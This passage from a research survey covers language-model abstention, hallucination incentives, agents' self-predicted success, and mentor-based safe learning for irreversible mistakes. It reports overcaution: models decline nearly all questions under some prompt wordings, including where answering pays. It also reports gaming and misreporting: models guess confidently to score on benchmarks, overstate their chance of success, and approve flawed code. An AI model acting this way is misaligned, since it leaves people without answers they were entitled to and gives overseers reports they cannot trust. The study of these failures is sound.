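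A common assumption is that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes. Reweighting the old labelled data then gives an estimate, but only if the old and new inputs overlap enough. Steinhardt and Liang's method allows both the inputs and their relation to the labels to change. It assumes that each input has three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the true label is known. It also requires the model to add together its evidence from the three views.

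A simple case shows why three views are enough. Suppose three classifiers, one for each view, choose between two labels, and each is equally accurate on both. Write aᵢ for the accuracy of classifier i, and let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. If their errors are independent given the label, then for any two of them

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = cᵢ × cⱼ.

Suppose the first two classifiers agree on 74 percent of cases, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The products c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and the first classifier's accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the other two, and it needs no labels. Two classifiers would not be enough, because they give only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

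Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement, which is the swapped-digits problem again. Steinhardt and Liang choose the more favourable solution, so their estimate is right only if the model's answers still match the correct labels better than they would if rearranged.

The full method works with any number of classes and with losses that depend on the model's probabilities. It uses averages over pairs and triples of views instead of rates of agreement. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of classes but not on the size of the input. It needs more data if some classes are rare, and no amount is enough if the views carry no information about the label.

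Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. To make the views independent, they built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then changed the brightness of each pixel in new images according to its distance from the centre. The method estimated the model's error accurately at every level of distortion, using 10,000 unlabelled images for each level. They also used the estimates to retrain the model without new labels. With little distortion, the retrained model did worse than the original, but with heavy distortion it did far better and came close to a model trained on labelled images of the same kind.

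Real data rarely have independent views, and Steinhardt and Liang call the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. Even two common ways of writing a 4 would make the views dependent, because an open top in one part of the image makes an open top in another more likely. Their method can allow for such subtypes if the model's outputs distinguish them well enough.

If the classifiers' errors are dependent, the formula can badly overestimate accuracy, which is worse than underestimating it. Suppose three classifiers are each 80 percent accurate, but the first two always give the same answer, while the third errs independently. The formula then estimates the accuracy of the first two at 100 percent and the third at 68 percent. Language models from different developers would be a poor choice for the three views, since their errors were correlated in Liu's study of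 model panels.

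## Language models that decide whether to answer

A language model can decline a question by writing some version of "I don't know" in place of an answer. This is its fallback, and its applicability test is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Most work on language models has a single model estimate this likelihood for its own answers, though other methods abstain when several models give different answers or use detectors to reject unfamiliar inputs.

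### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. If a model is 80 percent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. If it is 70 percent sure, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

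The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems that may reject an input. Other scoring schemes reduce to the same rule. For example, if an exam gives 5 points for a correct answer, 2 for a blank and −7 for an error, the threshold is (2 + 7)/(5 + 7), which is again 0.75. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that varying t therefore covers every scheme of this kind, and that t = 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

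The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is good. If a model assigns 80 percent confidence to answers that are right only 60 percent of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points per question by answering at t = 0.75. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced two estimates that researchers still use. P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is its estimate, made before answering, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict to a useful degree which questions they would get right. The models they tested are now several generations old, and later results are more mixed.

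### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that models produce plausible falsehoods because both training and grading reward guessing. The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Take a collection of true statements about birthdays and mix in an equal number of random false ones. One can use the model to sort them, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Then

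share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × error rate of this sorting − two terms that are usually small.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so no method can reliably tell true claims from false ones about a birthday that never appears in the training text. A model that makes such claims must therefore often be wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next observation being something new is about equal to the share of past observations that have occurred exactly once. By this estimate, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result that did not include questions or abstentions.

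The theorem needs one of its terms to be small, which means that the total probability the model gives to its more likely statements must roughly match how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration, but later training can move them away from it. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

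The second half of the argument is that later training has not removed these errors because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so t = 0 and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, examines ten influential benchmarks. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and under its instructions, such an admission may still rank below an answer with factual errors.

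Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. With a prompt stating that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5 percent of the questions and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini.

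Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account when deciding whether to guess. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but they still answered too many. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, whereas declining every question would have scored zero.

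Accuracy grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. There is some direct evidence that this reward makes models guess. In preliminary work for *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-14B. One received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error or an abstention, while the other was penalised for errors. They then scored both copies on new questions, giving 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error. The copy trained without a penalty averaged −0.13 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the other averaged +0.03. The penalty also raised the scores of two smaller models, and of all three models on a second dataset.

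Changing the grading has limits. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so Kalai and colleagues grant that tests without a stated confidence requirement are closer to normal use. Even with better scoring, a model that sensibly declines a question scores below one that repeats a mistake in the answer key.

### Questions that have no answer

A model may decline to answer because it is unsure of the answer, such as who won an election, or because the question cannot be answered as asked, such as who won an election that never took place. Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench (2025) covers the second kind of question, including questions with missing information or false premises. It found that training models to reason step by step made them abstain less.

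Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested abstention on about 62,000 invented terms and names. They made these by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never occur in a corpus of more than two trillion tokens, so any information a model gives about them is made up. Six widely used open models treated the inventions as real 16 percent of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33 percent when asked what they meant, a question that presupposes they exist.

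The rates ranged from 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent for Gemma 3 12B. But a low rate can be misleading, because the models that declined most of the invented terms also tended to decline more of the real ones. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models from 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that larger models and reasoning models often abstained no more than small general-purpose ones.

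Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked whether the same signal can detect both unanswerable questions and wrong answers. He gave five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions from a benchmark called SelfAware. A model's confidence in its answer, measured by the probability it gave to its own words, was fairly good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. It was much worse at detecting unanswerable questions. For that task, the AUROCs were:

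| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it knows | 0.61 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Simple classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| Simple classifier on the words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The last row shows that the excellent SelfAware results are partly due to how the questions are worded. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and use different words from the answerable ones, so a classifier can identify them without any access to the model. CREPE is a harder test because all its questions come from one internet forum, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. The models answered those questions as fluently as the sound ones. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity for SelfAware questions scored 0.65 to 0.70 on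 CREPE, so part of what it learned transferred to the new dataset.

Telling a model to look for false premises does not give it the ability to recognise them. Given this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74 percent of false premises but also 57 percent of sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the questions that the internal classifier rated most likely to have false premises, the model challenged 42 percent of false premises and 14 percent of sound questions. If a quarter of questions have false premises, as in the original forum, about 70 percent of the challenges would be mistaken without the classifier and 50 percent with it.

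Wagner sets separate thresholds for whether the question has an answer and whether the model's answer is right. He required a policy to answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds let through 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test set, while a single confidence threshold that met the same limits let through 5. A learned combination of the two signals let through 13, but it doesn't show which problem caused a refusal. These figures are rough because the test set had only 16 correct answers.

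### Stated penalties and actual decisions

Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires models to act on the threshold they are given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the rule for a given t. In half of the tests, it also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates on 500 factual questions were:

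| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The wording of the prompt greatly changed how often the models abstained, but the threshold had almost no effect. Without the extra line, the models abstained slightly less when the penalty for errors rose. The models that abstained 91 percent of the time did so just as often when the penalty was low, so that figure doesn't show that they were being careful about a high penalty.

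Moon also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer is fixed and it declines at one threshold, it should also decline at every higher one. The models broke this rule on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40 percent. Another test removed the need to estimate confidence by telling the model the probability that its candidate answer was correct. A model told 70 percent, for example, should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

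These results don't carry over directly to the strongest models. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, and two of Moon's 14-billion-parameter models responded much more clearly to a stated probability. But when those two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent still changed their abstention rates by less than 4 percentage points. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 47 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent, where almost any reasonable guess is worth making. *I-CALM* (2026), which uses only the prompt to encourage abstention, found that models reacted far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward.

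### Agents that predict their own success

An agent that misjudges its own ability can waste many minutes of work on a task it cannot complete. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming problems before they tried. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

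Barkan and colleagues then offered the models nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for solving a problem and losing $1 for failing. These payoffs correspond to the abstention rule with t = 0.5. They chose the problems so that each model could solve about half of them, and let the model see the results of its earlier contracts. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed close to zero.

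Given their own estimates of their chances, the models made decisions that roughly maximised expected reward. They responded sensibly to a clear penalty but still took on too much because those estimates were too high. This is a problem for the guessing-incentive argument as a full explanation. A better scoring rule at test time can't fix the estimates, although one used throughout training might improve them.

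Working on a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates either. In a third experiment, ten models worked through 500 software problems and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model wrote the solution, and other copies estimated the chance that it would work. Some saw only the task, some reviewed the finished solution, and some reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs.

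| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, seeing the solution made the predictions slightly worse at separating successes from failures. With 100 tasks these differences could be chance, but the reviewers' comments suggest the predictions got worse because the reviewers tended to approve of code that looked plausible. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a missing field an 85 percent chance of working, and the fix failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the fix a 25 percent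 chance.

Looking for bugs reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model's improvement came from a general drop in confidence, of 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues reduced its gap to 0.01 by rescaling the original estimates, but this requires known outcomes from similar tasks. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones, so the reviewers may have found real problems. Searching for bugs raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

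These three models date from around the end of 2025, and more capable agents have since replaced them. Self-prediction improved within the Claude family, which gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, but the other two families that Barkan and colleagues tested show that greater ability does not automatically bring better self-prediction.

### Training a model to abstain

One way to improve a model's decisions is to train it on examples of when to answer. Moon did this with OLMo 3 7B, using trivia questions and two thresholds, t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. Afterwards, the model answered 31 percent of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17 percent at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. Its caution also depended on the prompt's wording. At t = 0.75 it answered 1 percent of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90 percent. After training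 on four thresholds, the model answered less often as t rose, but the extra sentence still removed its caution. The model trained on two thresholds declined every question in a different set of 300 factual questions at both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though Moon ran it only once.

Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, with the scoring rule as the reward. All four versions of the training scored much better than the original model, mainly because they made it answer less often. But on TriviaQA they only came close to the score for never answering, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, all four fell below it. The comparisons between versions were inconclusive.

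Raising the penalty for errors doesn't always change what the model learns, because this kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose all eight responses to a question are answers, some right and some wrong. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring, raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers each reward by 0.3, so the differences between them stay the same. The higher penalty affects training only if at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

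### Filtering the answers

A separate selector can decide whether to show an answer, without changing the model that wrote it. Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge 8,000 answers to trivia questions as right or wrong. They compared it with a simpler filter that used the original model's P(True), adjusted to match observed accuracy. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the results were:

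| Questions | Method | Share answered | Wrong among those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Simple filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The selector scored higher than the filter on both sets, but on NQ-Open it still scored below zero, the score for never answering. It ranked answers fairly well there, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54 percent of the answers it released were right. Part of the shortfall came from the automatic marking, which accepted only listed answers. A reviewer found 19 correct responses marked wrong in a sample of 75 from NQ-Open. Correcting them raised the selector's score to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped.

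Moon found a similar problem with a threshold applied to adjusted P(True) scores. When he made the adjustment with TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, the system answered 29 percent of questions at t = 0.75 and did worse than one that never answered. When he made the adjustment with PopQA, the harder set, and applied it to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, which did less harm.

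Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the system first answers a sample of questions with known answers and gives each response an uncertainty score. It then picks a cutoff that lets through the desired share of responses. Apart from small corrections,

accuracy when answering ≥ (share of correct responses let through × overall accuracy) / share of all responses let through.

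Suppose a model gets 40 percent of questions right, and a cutoff that lets through half of its responses keeps 80 percent of the correct ones. At least 64 percent of the answers it shows should then be right. Xu and colleagues improved the uncertainty score by measuring how strongly the parts of the network that store facts had shaped the response. With this score, the model's answers were right 75 percent of the time on average across six datasets.

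*Pause and Reflect* (2026) instead limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. Even with a 10 percent limit, half of the system's answers may be wrong if it answers only 20 percent of questions. The paper also proves that abstaining raises accuracy exactly when answers that pass the cutoff are more likely to be correct than answers in general. *Score × Decoder* (2026) warns that a score that ranks several answers to the same question well may be useless for abstention, because a single cutoff works only if a given score means the same thing for every question.

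Both conformal guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the sample. They don't cover a change of dataset, so applying such a system to a new one requires a fresh sample with known answers.

### Learning from outcomes

An agent's own successes and failures can also supply the known answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. At each step the agent stated its confidence c that the attempt would eventually succeed. It received a reward based on

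1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected value of this reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 20 percent, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.8 earns 0.48.

The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success is rare. About 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts took many more steps, so only 6 percent of all steps came from successful attempts. An agent that stated the same low confidence at every step would also have had a small gap. The agent also got somewhat better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66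 percent, depending on the training version.

Hathidara then compared different attempts at the same task and found no clear improvement on ALFWorld. The agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts were going badly. When he repeated the training in a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent got better at comparing attempts in the first few steps. That agent had trained in TextWorld itself, so the result shows that the method can work in more than one environment, but not that confidence learned in one is reliable in another. An operator could use the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give it, but on ALFWorld it would be little help in deciding when to step in.

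## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that predicts it will fail still needs a safe alternative. The scoring rules for language models give a wrong answer a finite penalty, so later right answers can make up for it, but a surgical robot that makes a fatal cut can't compensate by operating well afterwards. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a vehicle crash or a serious medical error, and look for conditions under which a learner can avoid one while still learning.

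Ordinary regret guarantees are of little use here because they assume that good later rounds can offset bad early ones. UCB1 plays every arm at least once, even if one arm is a treatment that would kill the patient. Exp3's regret bound of 3,097 over a million rounds is low for ordinary rewards, but if each unit of lost reward were a fatal accident, the bound would allow about 3,000 of them.

Sometimes trial and error can't work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell beforehand which is which, so whatever its strategy, there is a version of the problem in which it ends up in Hell at least half the time. To do better, it needs information from someone else.

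### Learning from a mentor

In the 2024 model, the agent sees an input in each round and then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

chance of no catastrophe in T rounds = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

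Small risks add up quickly under this rule. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in every round has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As the number of rounds T grows, total regret should approach zero, not just the average per round, and so should the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. The agent learns only from the mentor and never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Unlike a "knows what it knows" learner, the agent may make mistakes, as long as they add little risk.

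To learn about situations the mentor hasn't seen, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If x is the present input and x′ an earlier one, then for some number L,

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

With L = 1, copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance 0.01 changes the chance of surviving that round by at most one percentage point. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail for distances based on size alone, and the agent would need a different distance measure that put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to compute the distances.

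### When the agent asks

The algorithm has a policy class, a set of possible rules the mentor might be following, and works like this:

1. Use a version of exponential weights over the policies to propose an action.
2. Among the unfamiliar inputs on which the mentor has already given advice, find the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that input is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor and follow the advice. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

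The agent also asks for help in a small random share of rounds to keep its weights up to date. The exponential weights limit how often its action differs from the mentor's, and step 3 limits how much risk each difference can add. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of differences times the largest risk that any one of them adds.

This doesn't work for every policy class. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, any agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that goes to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

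Suppose there are a million rounds with random inputs, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess in them, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong choice adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 is about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, each wrong choice would add so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 60 percent chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer than rounds.

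The positive result covers policy classes that are learnable in the ordinary online setting. It holds if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in small regions. It also holds if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. In either case, the added risk and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help go to zero as T grows.

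The rates depend heavily on n, the number of input variables. Over T rounds, the added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to 1 percent and 10 percent with one variable, but 52 percent and 72 percent with ten.

### A valve with an unknown threshold

A simpler algorithm from the same paper works when there is a single input variable. Suppose a controller reads a pressure between 0 and 1 and must decide whether to open a valve. The mentor opens it above a certain pressure, which the controller doesn't know. Let L = 1. For a run of a million rounds, the controller does the following:

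1. Divide the range into 10,000 intervals.
2. If the mentor has never given advice within the current interval, ask.
3. Otherwise, copy the earlier advice.
4. Once an interval has been used 100 times, split it in half. A half that contains no earlier advice will need a new question.

The controller can make mistakes only in the interval that contains the threshold, because advice about one side of the threshold does not apply to the other. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, the width of the interval. If the controller never split the interval and every reading fell there, the mistakes could make a catastrophe almost certain. With splitting, the added risk is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 before the first split, at most 0.005 between the first and second, and so on, so the total is at most 0.02.

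| Rounds | Starting intervals | Maximum questions | Share of rounds | Maximum added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 2 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 5 million | 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points |

These limits hold even if an adversary picks the readings. In ordinary online prediction, thresholds aren't learnable against an adversary, who can keep choosing readings in the range where the learner is still unsure. Such readings get closer to the threshold over time, and here the wrong action does almost no harm near the threshold.

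### Irreversible worlds and absent mentors

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, without resets, in a world where their actions have lasting effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and from then on is affected only by the mentor's own actions. An agent that falls into a trap is therefore measured against everything the mentor goes on to earn.

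Much the same algorithm works, because an agent that can avoid catastrophe in general also stays close to the states the mentor would have reached. With one input variable, lost reward and the number of questions both grow like T^(3/4) over T rounds, or about 32,000 in a million rounds. With ten variables, the figure is about 534,000. Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances, which they compare to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar data, and no such detector exists.

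*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor. The agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Committing is worthwhile on the most familiar input, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar. For example, if the reward is 1 minus the distance from the familiar input, committing at a distance of 1,000 loses 999. An agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very distant inputs are common enough.

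The algorithm commits only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero. But when the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what reward it would have received by committing, so if every input is very far from the familiar one, it has no safe way to learn.

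Language-model agents can use a similar fallback without new training. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests a prompt that tells the agent to quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any action it might take next. The prompt raised safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

### Agents that asked too late

Experiments show that much depends on recognising when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

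Asking when the agent was unsure which action to take improved its results, but most of the questions came after it had passed the coin and reached the wall. Using an anomaly detector to decide when to ask worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Asking at random did about as well as the best detector and much better than asking when unsure, probably because many of the random questions came early in the level.

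To find out what good timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the raw image and asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 percent) than when it wasn't (13.4 percent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin, just as the image classifier's features didn't separate dogs from cats.

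### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a Bayesian agent that needs no measure of distance. It has a prior over possible models of the world and another over models of the mentor. In each round it does the following:

1. Keep the most probable world-models until together they cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95 percent.
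2. Give each plan a worst-case value, the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts for it.
3. Choose the plan with the highest worst-case value.
4. Draw a world-model and a mentor-model at random from the posterior, and calculate the reward the mentor would expect. Let the mentor act if this exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if even the best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

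The agent is certain to defer only if, for every plan, at least one of the models it has kept predicts zero reward. If a single model predicts disaster for one plan, the agent can choose another plan instead of deferring.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a particular tank running dry. The class of models includes an altered copy of the true world, in which reward drops to zero forever once the tank is dry. While the tank has water in it, this copy predicts everything as well as the true model does, so the data can't make it less probable relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps the copy. Any plan that empties the tank then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers. The chance that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

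(1 − β) / (prior probability of the altered copy).

The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But if the copy has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk to 1 percent requires a β of 99.999999 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model and its altered copies start with higher probabilities.

The same caution applies to harmless new events, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid many useful new actions unless the mentor takes them first. The agent can still learn to do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more often. In the long run, its policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero, but there is no bound on how long this takes. The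 guarantees also require the true world to be in the agent's class of models, and the calculations are infeasible for any rich class.

### What these fallbacks take for granted

A guarantee measured against a mentor is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that where no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a mentor who only steps in to stop bad actions, because such a mentor may not recognise a dangerous plan, even one too complicated for them to carry out.

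The models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, and that nothing bad happens while the agent waits. An agent without a mentor needs an action that is always safe. Stopping may be safe for a car in an empty car park but not for one on a railway crossing.

Help can also run short when many agents ask at once. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote operators, each car asks once per hour of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The operators can handle 1,200 requests an hour, so they keep up. If something makes every car ask every 20 minutes of driving, the operators fall behind until each request takes about 20 minutes, and the cars spend half their time waiting. A theorem that a single agent asks less and less over time does not rule this out, because one event can make the whole fleet unsure at once.

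### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, operates. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Videos from the outage showed several of the cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Bloomberg).

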